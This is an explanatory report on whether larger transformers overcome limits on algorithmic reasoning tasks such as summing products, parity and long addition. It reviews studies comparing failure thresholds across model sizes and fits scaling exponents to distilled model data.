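# Does making transformers larger remove their limits on algorithmic reasoning?

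## What does it mean for a reasoning limit not to depend on model size?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind essentially all large language models, which produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and engineers usually measure a model's size by counting them. Adding parameters has made these models better at many tasks, but researchers disagree about its effect on long sums, long multiplications, searches through networks of links, and chains of facts. Models get short cases of these tasks right and long ones wrong. Some researchers hold that models start to fail at the same length however many parameters they have, and infer that the cause lies in the transformer's design. Others hold that this length increases with size. Neither view can be assessed until "size" and "limit" are clearly defined.

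### One pass through the network

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The vectors then pass through *L* layers in sequence. In each layer, attention moves information between positions. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each position. It multiplies the query at each position by the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to choose the next token. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe these steps formally in *On the Expressive Power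 of Transformers*.

The number of layers is the depth, and the size of the vector is the width. Suppose the input is 3×2 + 6×5. A network could use attention in an early layer to bring the 3 to the position of the 2, where the feed-forward block computes 3×2 = 6. The same layer can also compute 6×5 = 30, since neither product depends on the other. The addition depends on both products, so it must happen in a later layer. Depth therefore limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass, while width determines how much information each position can hold.

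A transformer's parameter count grows faster with width than with depth. Each layer has its own weight matrices, with sides roughly proportional to the width *d*, so a network with *L* layers has roughly *L* × *d*² parameters. Doubling the depth doubles the count, while doubling the width quadruples it. In the Llama Team's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and the 405-billion-parameter model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. The larger model has about fifty times the parameters but only about four times the depth.

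A model produces text one token at a time, appending each chosen token to the input and running the whole stack again. If the added tokens are intermediate results (3×2 = 6, 6×5 = 30), a later pass can fetch the 30 by attention instead of recomputing it. Such written steps before the answer are called a chain of thought. They mainly allow more steps in sequence, because each new token brings another full pass that can use what earlier passes wrote. Reasoning without written steps is called single-pass, or latent, reasoning, and every dependent step has to fit into the layers. Researchers often count these steps in hops, where a hop is one lookup in a chain and each lookup needs the result of the one before. For example, finding the birthplace of a novel's author takes two hops.

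### An example: the sum of K products

An algorithmic task is one that a known exact procedure solves at every problem size. Examples include addition and parity, which is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, explain why such tasks are useful for testing models. The tester can set the difficulty and check answers easily, and a model need not rely on guesswork or exhaustive search because an efficient procedure exists.

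One task in *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is to add up K independent products of single digits. At K = 2 the problem might be 3×2 + 6×5, and at K = 30 it is a sum of thirty such products. The task is compositional, meaning that a solver combines the results of simpler sub-tasks. K is the instance size, generally written *n*, which sets how large a problem is.

Varying K matters because success on small instances does not show whether a model has learned a procedure or memorized the answers. Leaving out zeros, there are 81 single-digit products, so there are 6,561 possible problems at K = 2 and about 3.5 billion at K = 5. A large enough model could store the answers for the first few sizes, but none could store them all at K = 30. More generally, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) treats a task as a family of problems,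 one for each *n*, and examines theories about whether a single model of fixed size can solve the whole family.

The failure threshold is the instance size at which a model's accuracy falls below a stated level, so it depends on the level chosen. If a model solves 95% of problems at K = 15, 80% at K = 20 and 40% at K = 30, its threshold is between 15 and 20 at the 90% level, and between 20 and 30 at the 50% level. Altabaa and colleagues use 90%, after rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero, which is sensible for tasks like parity, where guessing is right half the time. The precision of a threshold also depends on which sizes are tested. If only 20 and 30 are tested, a model whose accuracy falls below the level at 21 can't be distinguished from one whose accuracy does so at 29.

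### Three claims

Someone who says that transformers have a limit that size does not remove may mean any of these:

(a) Every model of fixed size fails at some *n*.

(b) Larger models fail at the same *n* as smaller ones.

(c) Larger models fail later than smaller ones, but with diminishing returns.

Only (b) is scale invariance, meaning that the failure threshold stays the same as the parameter count grows. Claim (a) is that every model is defeated by some *n*, which may differ from model to model, while (b) requires a single *n* that defeats every model. So (b) does not follow from (a), though the two are easy to confuse.

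Claim (a) is weaker than it looks, because it holds for anything that makes occasional uncorrected mistakes. Suppose a model writes out its steps, gets each one right with probability 99%, independently of the others, and never checks its work. The chance that all K steps are right is 0.99^K, which drops below one half at K = 69 and keeps falling as K grows. The same would be true of a person who worked this way, so we learn little about transformers in particular from a demonstration of (a).

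A formula that Laber and colleagues fit to their data has room for all three claims. They take the probability that a model with *N* parameters solves a problem of size *n* to be

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) · exp(−n/ν)

where p₀ is the accuracy at the easy end, p∞ is the floor at which accuracy settles for very large *n*, and ν is the scale over which it decays. With p₀ = 1 and p∞ = 0, accuracy reaches a level *q* at n = ν · ln(1/q), so the failure threshold at any level is proportional to ν. They then let ν grow with model size as a power, ν ∝ N^β. In these terms, and with the floor at zero, claim (a) amounts to saying that ν is finite for every *N*. Claim (b) is that β = 0, and claim (c) that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, doubling the threshold takes four times the parameters, and a tenfold threshold takes a hundred times.

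A small β is hard to tell from zero. At β = 0.1, a thirtyfold increase in parameters raises the threshold by about 40%, for example from 20 to 28. This difficulty affects any report of type (b), such as the finding by Patil and colleagues that every model they tested collapses between 20 and 30 products.

### What grows when a model gets bigger

At least six things tend to grow together when a developer releases a larger model: total parameters, active parameters, depth, width, training data, and the number of tokens the model uses to answer. Claims (b) and (c) don't distinguish between them.

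A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block with many alternative blocks, called experts, and a routing function that picks a few experts for each token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral-8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active. The gap has since widened, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active, less than 4%.

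These quantities can vary independently. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) includes two networks with the same 15 layers, width of 1,664, number of active parameters and amount of training text, but one has 1 billion total parameters and the other has 8.5 billion. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen3 30B-A3B as having nearly four times the total parameters of Qwen3 8B and a third more layers, but half the width and well under half the active parameters, so which model is larger depends on the measure. Depth can also grow without new parameters. In Raschka's listing, GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, which makes 106 layer applications per token.

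Training data and the number of tokens a model generates when answering are not part of the network's shape, but in practice they change with it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "thinking budget" that lets a user decide how much the model writes before it answers, so the same weights can perform at several levels.

Now compare two released models from different developers, using the figures in the Llama and Qwen reports.

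| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 235 billion | 29 |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 22 billion | 2.8 |
| Layers | 32 | 94 | 2.9 |
| Training tokens | about 15 trillion | about 36 trillion | 2.4 |
| Written reasoning | no separate mode | optional, adjustable budget | |

If the two models fail at the same K, size could still affect the limit. Total size increases 29-fold, but active parameters and depth each increase less than threefold, so the test is a weak one if either of those is what matters. Other differences between the models may also offset an effect of size. For example, the Qwen Team used reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, whereas the Llama Team deliberately kept to simpler post-training methods. If the two models fail at different K, any difference listed in the table could be the cause, and we cannot tell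 which from a single comparison. Adding more unrelated models does not help much, since each brings its own differences.

Comparing models within a single family is a better test, but they can still differ in more than size. The Llama Team trained its smaller models for much longer than is efficient by the usual calculation, and then used the largest model to improve them. The best evidence comes from pairs of models that differ in only one respect, like the two 15-layer networks above.

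### What weights can encode and what training finds

Even if a well-controlled comparison found a threshold that does not change with model size, its cause would still be unclear. The limit could be one of expressivity, meaning that no setting of the model's weights solves the task, or of learnability, meaning that such a setting exists but training does not find it. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that theorists have worked mostly on expressivity, and that much of this work does not address how a model could learn what its weights can encode.

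More parameters could remove a transformer's expressivity limit on graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a route of links joins two points. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can do this on graphs with a diameter (the longest distance, in links, between any two connected points) of up to 3^L. Two layers cover a diameter of 9 and three cover 27, so a two-layer network that falls short on graphs of diameter 20 needs only a third layer. The extra parameters must go into depth, however, because putting the same number into additional experts in the two existing layers would leave the proven reach at 9. Other expressivity theorems concern limits that hold at any fixed depth.

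Parity shows a limit on what transformers can learn, and more parameters might well not remove it. Transformers can express parity, at least if their width may grow with the length of the string, but the right weights are hard to find. Altabaa and colleagues summarise an argument by Hahn and Rofin that explains why. Flipping any single bit flips the answer, so parity is as sensitive to its input as a function can be. This makes the good settings of the weights sharp and isolated, and so hard to reach by gradual adjustment. The sensitivity is a property of the task, so it stays the same when the network gets bigger. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (2026) treats networks of infinite size, which can express anything, and so studies their inductive bias, the tendency of training to arrive at some solutions rather than others.

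A related notion is length generalization, which is success on instances larger than any seen in training. Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models*, list it, under the name productivity, among the standard tests of compositional ability. Poor length generalization could make (b) true with no architectural cause. If every developer trains on text that almost never contains sums of thirty products, and models do not generalize far beyond the lengths seen in training, then models of all sizes may fail at about the same K. The threshold would be scale-invariant, but better training data would move it.

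### Why forecasters care

Forecasters extrapolate from resources to abilities. A common measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Long tasks contain many dependent steps, so a threshold in *n* could cap the time horizon. If β is zero for a step that a task cannot avoid, adding parameters won't raise the threshold, and forecasters should watch for changes in architecture, training data or tools instead. If β is positive, larger models can raise the threshold, and the exponent determines how much larger they must be. If writing out steps gets round the limit, the extra computation happens when the model answers. As Laber and colleagues note, developers can spread the cost of training over every later query, but each query needs its own answer-time computation.

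## Do released models of very different sizes fail at the same point?

The most direct recent claim that models of different sizes fail at the same point concerns the sum of K products, one of nine algebra tests that Patil and colleagues published in April 2026. They object that ordinary benchmarks mix sources of difficulty. A long expression usually also has more brackets, more intermediate results and harder operators, so it is unclear which of these caused a wrong answer. Their generator therefore raises one source of difficulty at a time and keeps the other eight at their minimum. Besides K, the tests vary the depth of nested brackets, the number of operations inside each half of a two-part expression, the number of identical terms in a sum such as 7+7+7, and the length of a chain in which each step needs the previous result. The other four vary the length of an addition, the operator,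 the number of digits and the number of valid solution methods.

Patil and colleagues tested five open models (Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3) and two proprietary ones (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini), all from 2024 or 2025. They report using 50 problems at each level of difficulty. A computer algebra program verified every problem. Each model received the same instruction to solve step by step and put its final answer on a marked line. An answer counted as right if it fell within 0.5% of the true value.

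For the sum of products, Patil and colleagues tried fourteen values of K between 2 and 200. All seven models scored 100% at every value up to 12 and 0% at 30 and every value above it. Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 235B failed at the same point, although Qwen3 235B has about thirty times as many parameters. Patil and colleagues infer that the architecture imposes the limit. They argue that attention has no registers in which to keep K intermediate values at once and that larger models do not gain any, so for working memory "scale offers no rescue whatsoever". They also think more training data could not help.

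### Does the task require K values at once?

A solver can add K products one at a time, keeping only the running total and the next product, whether K is 3 or 300. For 3×2 + 6×5 + 4×7, it can compute 6, then add 30 to get 36, then add 28 to get 64. The models had instructions to write out their steps, so they could put the running total in the text. Even a model that lists all K products before adding them does not have to hold them, because attention can look back at each one. A failure at K = 30 is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot hold thirty values at once. For the same reason, theorems about what attention can do in a single pass do not settle the matter.

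Qwen3 235B solved 67% of the nested-bracket problems at depth 7, but this does not conflict with the claim that no model can hold thirty values in memory. Patil and colleagues say that an expression nested to depth *d* requires 2^d partial results at once, which is 128 at depth 7. That figure applies to expressions that branch on both sides. The test problems have the form 3+7×(6+5×(2+...)), where each bracket contains only numbers and one further bracket, so a solver who starts from the inside never carries more than one result.

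Patil and colleagues cite Gong and Zhang's *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024) as formal support for the limit, but that paper reports an experiment and leaves a mathematical proof to future work. Gong and Zhang trained tiny transformers on the N-back task, which involves reading a series of letters and reporting whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In a network with one layer, one attention head (a single set of attention weights) and no feed-forward block, accuracy fell as N rose. Most of the variants with a second layer or more heads scored above 95% on every version of the task, and their accuracy declined only slightly as N rose.

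*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) offers better support for a shared difficulty. Gong gave the N-back task to 15 pretrained models of 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and all of them got worse as N rose. On a scale where 0 is chance, the median model fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6, and the largest fell from 4.28 to 1.15, so size helped much less when the load was high. On most of the matches that the models missed, the relevant heads were attending to the right letter, so storage was not the problem. The problem was interference between items. When Gong weakened the traces of the competing letters inside the largest model, its score at N = 3 rose from 1.60 to 3.38. This weakness appeared across a 200-fold range of size, but it caused a gradual decline, with no fixed number of items at which every model failed. The models were also tested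 only without written reasoning.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

Patil and colleagues report scores of 17%, 67% and 25%, which are possible with six or four problems but not with 50, because scores out of 50 must be multiples of 2%. Elsewhere they mention 50 problems per dimension, which would leave three or four for each value of K if they were spread over all fourteen values. If so, a score of 0% at K = 30 may mean none out of four, and a model that is right half the time would get that result once in sixteen attempts. The measured collapse is still real, since seven models scored zero at eight successive values of K, but each model's threshold remains uncertain.

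The test adds to this uncertainty because it includes no value of K between 12 and 20, so two models that both fail in that gap could have thresholds that differ by a factor of up to about 1.7. A difference that large between models with 8 and 235 billion parameters would correspond to an exponent β of about 0.15, or about 0.5 if active parameters are what matters (22 billion for Qwen3 235B). The data therefore fit both scale invariance and a threshold that grows as the square root of the active size.

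The stated range of sizes, from 8 to 235 billion parameters, is also wrong, since DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. The corrected range supports Patil and colleagues' argument better if total parameters are counted, because it is about 84-fold, but it is less than fivefold for active parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so only five of the models can be compared by size.

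Scores fall more sharply than they would if a model made independent errors at a constant rate. To score below 2% at K = 30, such a model would have to get each product and its addition right less than 88% of the time, and it would then solve only about a fifth of the problems at K = 12, where every model scored 100%. The zeros are even more surprising because the marking was lenient. A sum of thirty products of single digits comes to roughly 750, and an answer that was off by three still counted.

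Something other than steady error accumulation must therefore start causing failures between K = 12 and K = 30. One possible cause is a cap on output length, though Patil and colleagues do not report whether they set one. A solution that lists each product and then adds them one at a time might take 200 tokens at K = 12 and 500 at K = 30, so a cap between those lengths would cut off every model before its answer line, regardless of size. This is only a conjecture, and one of their results counts against it. Qwen3 235B still scored above 40% on sums of 101 single-digit numbers, which should take longer to write out than thirty products unless the model added them in groups. But that result counts equally against the memory explanation. Reading the models' actual replies would probably settle the question.

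None of the other six is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Qwen3 235B can run with or without this reasoning, and Patil and colleagues do not report which setting they used.

### Thresholds that do differ

The same study contains several thresholds that vary from model to model. The table gives the figures from its appendix.

| What grows | A model that fails early | A model that lasts longer |
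|---|---|---|
| Products to add (K) | all seven: 100% at 12, 0% at 30 | none |
| Depth of nested brackets | Llama 3 8B: 67% at 5, 0% at 6 | Qwen3 235B: 67% at 7, 17% at 8 |
| Operations in each half | Llama 3 8B: 17% at 3 | Qwen3 235B: 100% at 5, above 20% at 8 |
| Identical terms to count | Llama 3 8B: fails from 25 | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 100% at 300 |
| Steps in a dependent chain | GPT-4o Mini: 100% at 4, 0% at 5 | Qwen3 235B: above 0% at 9 |
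| Numbers in a plain addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0% at 101 | Qwen3 235B: above 40% at 101 |

Qwen3 235B handles deeper nesting and more operations per half than Llama 3 8B before failing, as expected if size helps a little. The two extra levels of nesting, for about thirty times the parameters, imply a β of roughly 0.1. A test with so few problems and such wide gaps could easily miss a threshold in K that grew at the same slow rate.

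Size clearly doesn't explain everything, however. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets every counting problem right, which Patil and colleagues attribute to the model treating 5+5+5+... as a multiplication and computing K × 5. If so, the other models fail at 25 or 60 terms because they don't find this shortcut, and their failures are weak evidence of any ceiling on counting. GPT-4o Mini's result on chains is harder to explain. It solves every sum of twelve products, which takes twelve multiplications and eleven additions, but no chain of five small steps. Perhaps the brackets or the larger running values cause these failures, but a general limit on sequential reasoning seems unlikely to.

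Patil and colleagues suggest that differences between models, such as those on nesting, come from training data, reasoning supervision or instruction tuning, but they conclude that agreement between models, as on K, comes from the architecture. Models would also agree if every developer's training text had the same gap, or if a fault in the test affected every model equally.

The ranking of the models is also uncertain, because the main text and the appendix disagree. In the main text, Claude 3.5 Haiku is the most resilient model on operations per half, scoring 20% at twelve operations when all others are at zero. In the appendix, it drops to 67% at five operations, while Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek V3 hold 100% there and last longest. The main text also has Claude 3.5 Haiku beating DeepSeek V3 on nesting "despite having far fewer parameters", but in the appendix Claude has fallen to zero at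 depth 6 and DeepSeek has not. The claim about relative size depends on Claude 3.5 Haiku's parameter count, which Anthropic has not released.

### What larger surveys find

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, avoid two of these problems. They tested 101 models on 44 algorithmic tasks, generating 1,000 new problems for each variation (100 for proprietary models), and shrank any problem whose solution would exceed a model's output limit. The easy suite covers arithmetic and counting, the medium suite covers number sequences, and the hard suite covers puzzles such as Sudoku, graph colouring and the Tower of Hanoi.

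In their results, accuracy rises with size, and they describe the gains as logarithmic. Averaged over the three suites, Qwen3 improves from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 46% at 1.7 billion, 60% at 8 billion, 66% at 14 billion and 68% at 32 billion. Qwen2.5, the previous generation, improves from 9% at 0.5 billion to 36% at 7 billion and 53% at 72 billion. As far as average accuracy can show, both fit claim (c), later failure with diminishing returns. But the returns do not always diminish. On the hard suite, Qwen2.5 gained 4 points between 14 and 32 billion parameters and 7 points between 32 and 72 billion.

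Srivastava and colleagues also conclude that most open models hit a hard ceiling of around 30 to 35% on hard problems. But their own leaderboard shows eleven open models above 35%, including Qwen3 14B at 43% and GPT-OSS-120B at 59%. Qwen3 8B scores 37%, beating Qwen2.5 72B at 33% with a ninth of the parameters. The smaller model is from a newer generation and wrote about 5,800 tokens per hard problem, compared with 900 for the larger one, so either its training or its longer reasoning could explain the difference. The ceiling also moves with training. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's own kinds of problem raised scores on the hard suite by 10 to 15%, though this was less than the 27 to 38% gain on the other two suites.

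The scores of the leading proprietary models don't isolate the effect of scale, because tools such as code execution can also raise them. GPT-5 scores 72% on the hard suite with tools and 50% without them. The lower score would put it behind GPT-OSS-120B.

In *BeyondBench*, most open models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs, with three to five discs and fail completely with six or more. But each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, from 31 with five discs to 63 with six, so a model that could carry out three times as many moves as another would manage only one or two more discs. Models that fail at the same number of discs can therefore have quite different abilities. On *ZebraLogic* (2025), a benchmark of logic puzzles, larger models without extended reasoning do better on smaller puzzles but gain little once a puzzle has more than about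 a million candidate solutions. The same caution applies here, because adding one row to a puzzle multiplies the candidates many times over.

The benefit of size also depends on the kind of algorithm. For *AlgBench*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had expert competitive programmers write over 3,000 new problems covering 27 algorithms. They told each model which algorithm to use and compared Qwen3 models of five sizes, four of which appear here with the percentage of problems solved.

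| Kind of algorithm | 4B | 14B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and sums on ordered lists | 64 | 71 | 58 | 74 |
| Plain procedures, such as recursion | 70 | 78 | 64 | 78 |
| Graph structure, such as network flow | 26 | 40 | 39 | 60 |
| Local optimization, such as greedy choice | 31 | 38 | 32 | 57 |
| Global optimization, such as dynamic programming | 25 | 34 | 32 | 39 |
| Heuristic search | 31 | 41 | 37 | 41 |

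Sun and colleagues conclude that size helps a great deal on graphs and local optimization, and only marginally on global optimization and heuristic search. Small gains in the first two rows, they suggest, reflect tasks that even small models mostly master. For heuristic search the conclusion seems fair, as a model with 235 billion parameters does no better than one with 14 billion. Global optimization is less clear, since a rise from 25% to 39% is larger in points than the rise on ordered lists. (They also give the relative gains as over 120% for local optimization and over 80% for graphs, but the figures in their tables are the other way round.)

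A bigger problem is that accuracy drops at 32 billion parameters in every row. Accuracy on local optimization barely changes between 4 and 32 billion, and nearly all of its improvement comes from the last model. That model may have had extra training, since Sun and colleagues list it as a July 2025 release and the smaller four as April 2025. It has fewer active parameters than the dense 32-billion model, so active size cannot explain the jump, but total size, greater depth or three more months of development might. Models distilled from a single teacher, as in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, allow a better-controlled comparison.

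### Different limits at the same size

In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a case in which models of equal size fail at different points, so parameter count alone does not decide where models fail. Their task gives a model a list of equalities between *n* variables, such as a1 = a2 and a2 = a5, and asks whether two of the variables are equal. Each possible equality appears in the list with probability *p*. For every *n* up to 144, they varied *p* from 0 to 1 and recorded the highest error rate.

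At n = 144, that peak was above 90% for DeepSeek-V3 and for DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning, and about 22% for Gemini 3 Flash. It was about 1% for GPT-5-mini and for DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode on. Zheng and colleagues describe the failure without reasoning as an architectural inability that holds "regardless of model scale", but they did not compare models across a range of sizes, and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly solves the task with the same number of parameters when it writes more.

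The failures cluster at particular densities of equalities. For DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, they peak near p = ln n/(n−1), where each variable has about five links at n = 144 and nearly all the variables begin to join into one group. For DeepSeek-R1-0528, an earlier reasoning model, they peak nearer p = 1/n, where each variable has about one link and the chains between variables are longest. An error rate of 90% on a yes-or-no question is far worse than guessing, so the model without reasoning must be answering "no" to most pairs that are connected. This fits its error rates by distance, which are 4% for directly linked variables, 58% at two links and about 85% at three. When Zheng and colleagues reworded the task in terms of connected points in a graph, the model's error rate fell, which would not be expected if the limit were purely architectural.

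Reasoning does not eliminate the problem. DeepSeek-R1-0528's average error stays under 1% up to seven links but roughly doubles with each additional link, from 0.04% at three to 0.78% at seven. Its peak error at n = 144 is 3.4%. At n = 200, DeepSeek-R1's error exceeds 10% near the difficult densities, even when the model answers only one question per list.

### A threshold in parameters

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, made the opposite claim, that size matters a great deal. They tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and reported that reasoning is poor in the smallest models and improves sharply above about 1.6 billion parameters. On 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy was 20% for GPT-2 XL, with 1.54 billion parameters, and 43% for Stable LM 2, with 1.64 billion.

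The 7% increase in parameters is unlikely to have caused this jump. Stable LM 2 (2024) was trained on far more text, and more varied text, than GPT-2 XL (2019). The OpenELM models do not show the jump. On formal deduction, the gap appears at other sizes, and some small models cross it. Hsiao and Dutta put the threshold for proof by cases at around 1.1 billion parameters because GPT-2 Large, with 762 million, scored 0%. But OpenELM-270M scored 41% with about a third as many.

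They also fine-tuned that 270-million-parameter model on about 1,600 worked examples, and its accuracy on proof by contradiction rose from 3% to 46%. GPT-2 XL had scored 0% on this rule. The fine-tuned Stable LM 2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that Hsiao and Dutta had placed just above the threshold, scored 22%.

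## How does the failure point move when one model family grows?

Models from different releases differ in more than size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. In September 2026 Laber and colleagues reduced this problem by testing five models with a common teacher, which had 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by distillation, fine-tuning smaller open models on the same set of about 800,000 examples so that they would reason like DeepSeek-R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. All five write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

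Each model attempted four tasks: adding *n* whole numbers between 0 and 100, finding the parity of a string of *n* bits, deciding whether a string of *n* brackets of three kinds closes and nests properly, and reporting the number at a given position in a list of *n* numbers. The tests used *n* = 2, 10 and every multiple of 50 up to 500, with 100 random problems at each size. A model could write up to 75,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. Laber and colleagues repeated the tests at three temperatures (the temperature controls how random the choice of each token is). Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for 0.6, the recommended setting.

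### From scores to an exponent

Laber and colleagues treat the number of right answers for each model at each *n* as the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin. The chance of a right answer follows the formula from the first section, in which accuracy falls from p₀ towards a floor p∞ as exp(−n/ν) and the decay scale ν grows with the parameter count *N* as N^β. Each model has its own ν, which can deviate randomly from this power law.

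A joint fit gives β ≈ 0.69 for addition, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 0.85. The interval is far from zero, so scale invariance fails for this task and these models. The decay scale rises from about 26 at 1.5 billion parameters to about 364 at 70 billion, and individual models typically deviate from the power law by about 20%.

The returns diminish, however. Doubling the parameters multiplies ν by 2^0.69, or 1.6. Doubling ν takes 2^(1/0.69), or 2.7, times as many parameters, and increasing it tenfold takes about 28 times as many.

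Laber and colleagues describe ν as a rough estimate of how many numbers a model can typically add. That estimate is too high, because accuracy at n = ν has already fallen to 1/e, or 37%, assuming it starts at 100% and falls toward zero. On the same assumptions, the 70-billion-parameter model drops below 90% at about 38 numbers and below 50% at about 252.

### Errors that compound

A solver that makes independent errors and never corrects them, like the one in the first section, would produce an exponential curve. If it handles each number correctly with probability *q*, it gets a sum of n numbers right with probability q^n, which equals exp(n · ln q). This matches the fitted curve when ν = −1/ln q, so when errors are rare, ν is close to one divided by the error rate. A ν of 26.4 gives q = exp(−1/26.4) = 0.963, an error rate of 3.7% per number. The table gives these values for all five models.

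| Parameters | ν | Error per number | 50% threshold | Accuracy at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26 | 3.7% | 18 | 2% |
| 7 billion | 67 | 1.5% | 46 | 22% |
| 14 billion | 131 | 0.76% | 91 | 47% |
| 32 billion | 212 | 0.47% | 147 | 62% |
| 70 billion | 364 | 0.27% | 252 | 76% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same relation to argue that short tests understate progress. When a model's per-step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a single-step test rises by only 0.9 points, but the task length at which its success rate falls to 50% rises from 69 steps to 693.

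The same arithmetic can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. For sums of 500 numbers, the fitted law with a floor of zero predicts accuracies of about 0%, 0.1% and 2% for the three smallest distilled models, and 9% and 25% for the two largest. Someone who tested the five models only at this length might conclude that an ability appears somewhere above 14 billion parameters, although the error per number fell with every increase in size.

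With a constant error rate, though, accuracy falls gradually as *n* grows. *n* must grow about 22-fold for accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%, since ln(0.1)/ln(0.9) is about 22. For a sharper fall, errors must become more frequent as the task gets longer, and several experiments find that they do.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two Gemini 2.5 models on three repetitive tasks: shifting every letter in a string, adding two long numbers, and multiplying strings of quantum operators. For all 19 accuracy curves, a constant error rate fitted much worse than a sharp drop in accuracy. Sinha and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had to look up a number at each turn of a conversation and add it to a running total. The error rate per turn rose as the conversation went on, partly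 because earlier mistakes made further mistakes more likely.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose how a smooth build-up of inaccuracies could cause an abrupt failure. They suppose that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate as the task gets longer, and that the model picks a wrong token only once the total crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, accuracy at length *c* is 1 − exp(−(c₀/c)²), where c₀ depends on the model and the prompt. Accuracy is then 98% at half of c₀, 63% at c₀ and 22% at twice c₀. With a constant error rate, accuracy that was 98% at half of c₀ would still be 92% at twice c₀. Their general formula fitted most of the data from eight tasks and three reasoning models, though it failed completely on one task.

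The evidence for independent errors is better in some narrower settings. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. Many mistakes came in columns whose digits sum to 9 or 10, where a model has to judge whether to carry. The position of the first such mistake was roughly as expected if the model failed on each of these columns independently with a fixed probability, and the match was closest for Gemma 3 27B. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed mostly by misaligning the two numbers, which ruins the whole answer at once.

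Laber and colleagues assumed an exponential curve, which fits their addition data well, but they did not compare it with a curve that drops suddenly. The two are hard to tell apart in the smallest model because nearly all of its drop in accuracy happens between the tests at sizes 2, 10 and 50. If errors become more frequent on longer sums, the rates in the table are averages over short and long lists. That would change the shape of each curve, but it probably wouldn't erase a 14-fold difference in ν.

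The success rates of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, depart from the exponential in the opposite direction. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since dropped the idea because later fits show the failure rate declining as tasks get longer. The 2026 paper adds that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same decline even if each task had a constant failure rate. This complication hardly arises for random sums, because sums of a given length are nearly all equally hard.

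### The other three tasks

Laber and colleagues fitted their data twice, once with the same floor p∞ for all five models and once with a separate floor for each. They compared the two fits by how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. The choice of floor changes the estimates of β little for addition but a great deal for the yes-or-no tasks (95% intervals in brackets).

| Task | β with a shared floor | β with separate floors | Better predictions |
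|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.85) | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.77) | shared |
| Index | 0.52 (0.19 to 0.86) | 0.42 (0.06 to 0.78) | shared, narrowly |
| Parity | 0.69 (0.40 to 0.98) | 0.25 (−0.07 to 0.57) | separate, by far |
| Brackets | 0.69 (0.31 to 1.06) | 0.07 (−0.17 to 0.30) | separate, by far |

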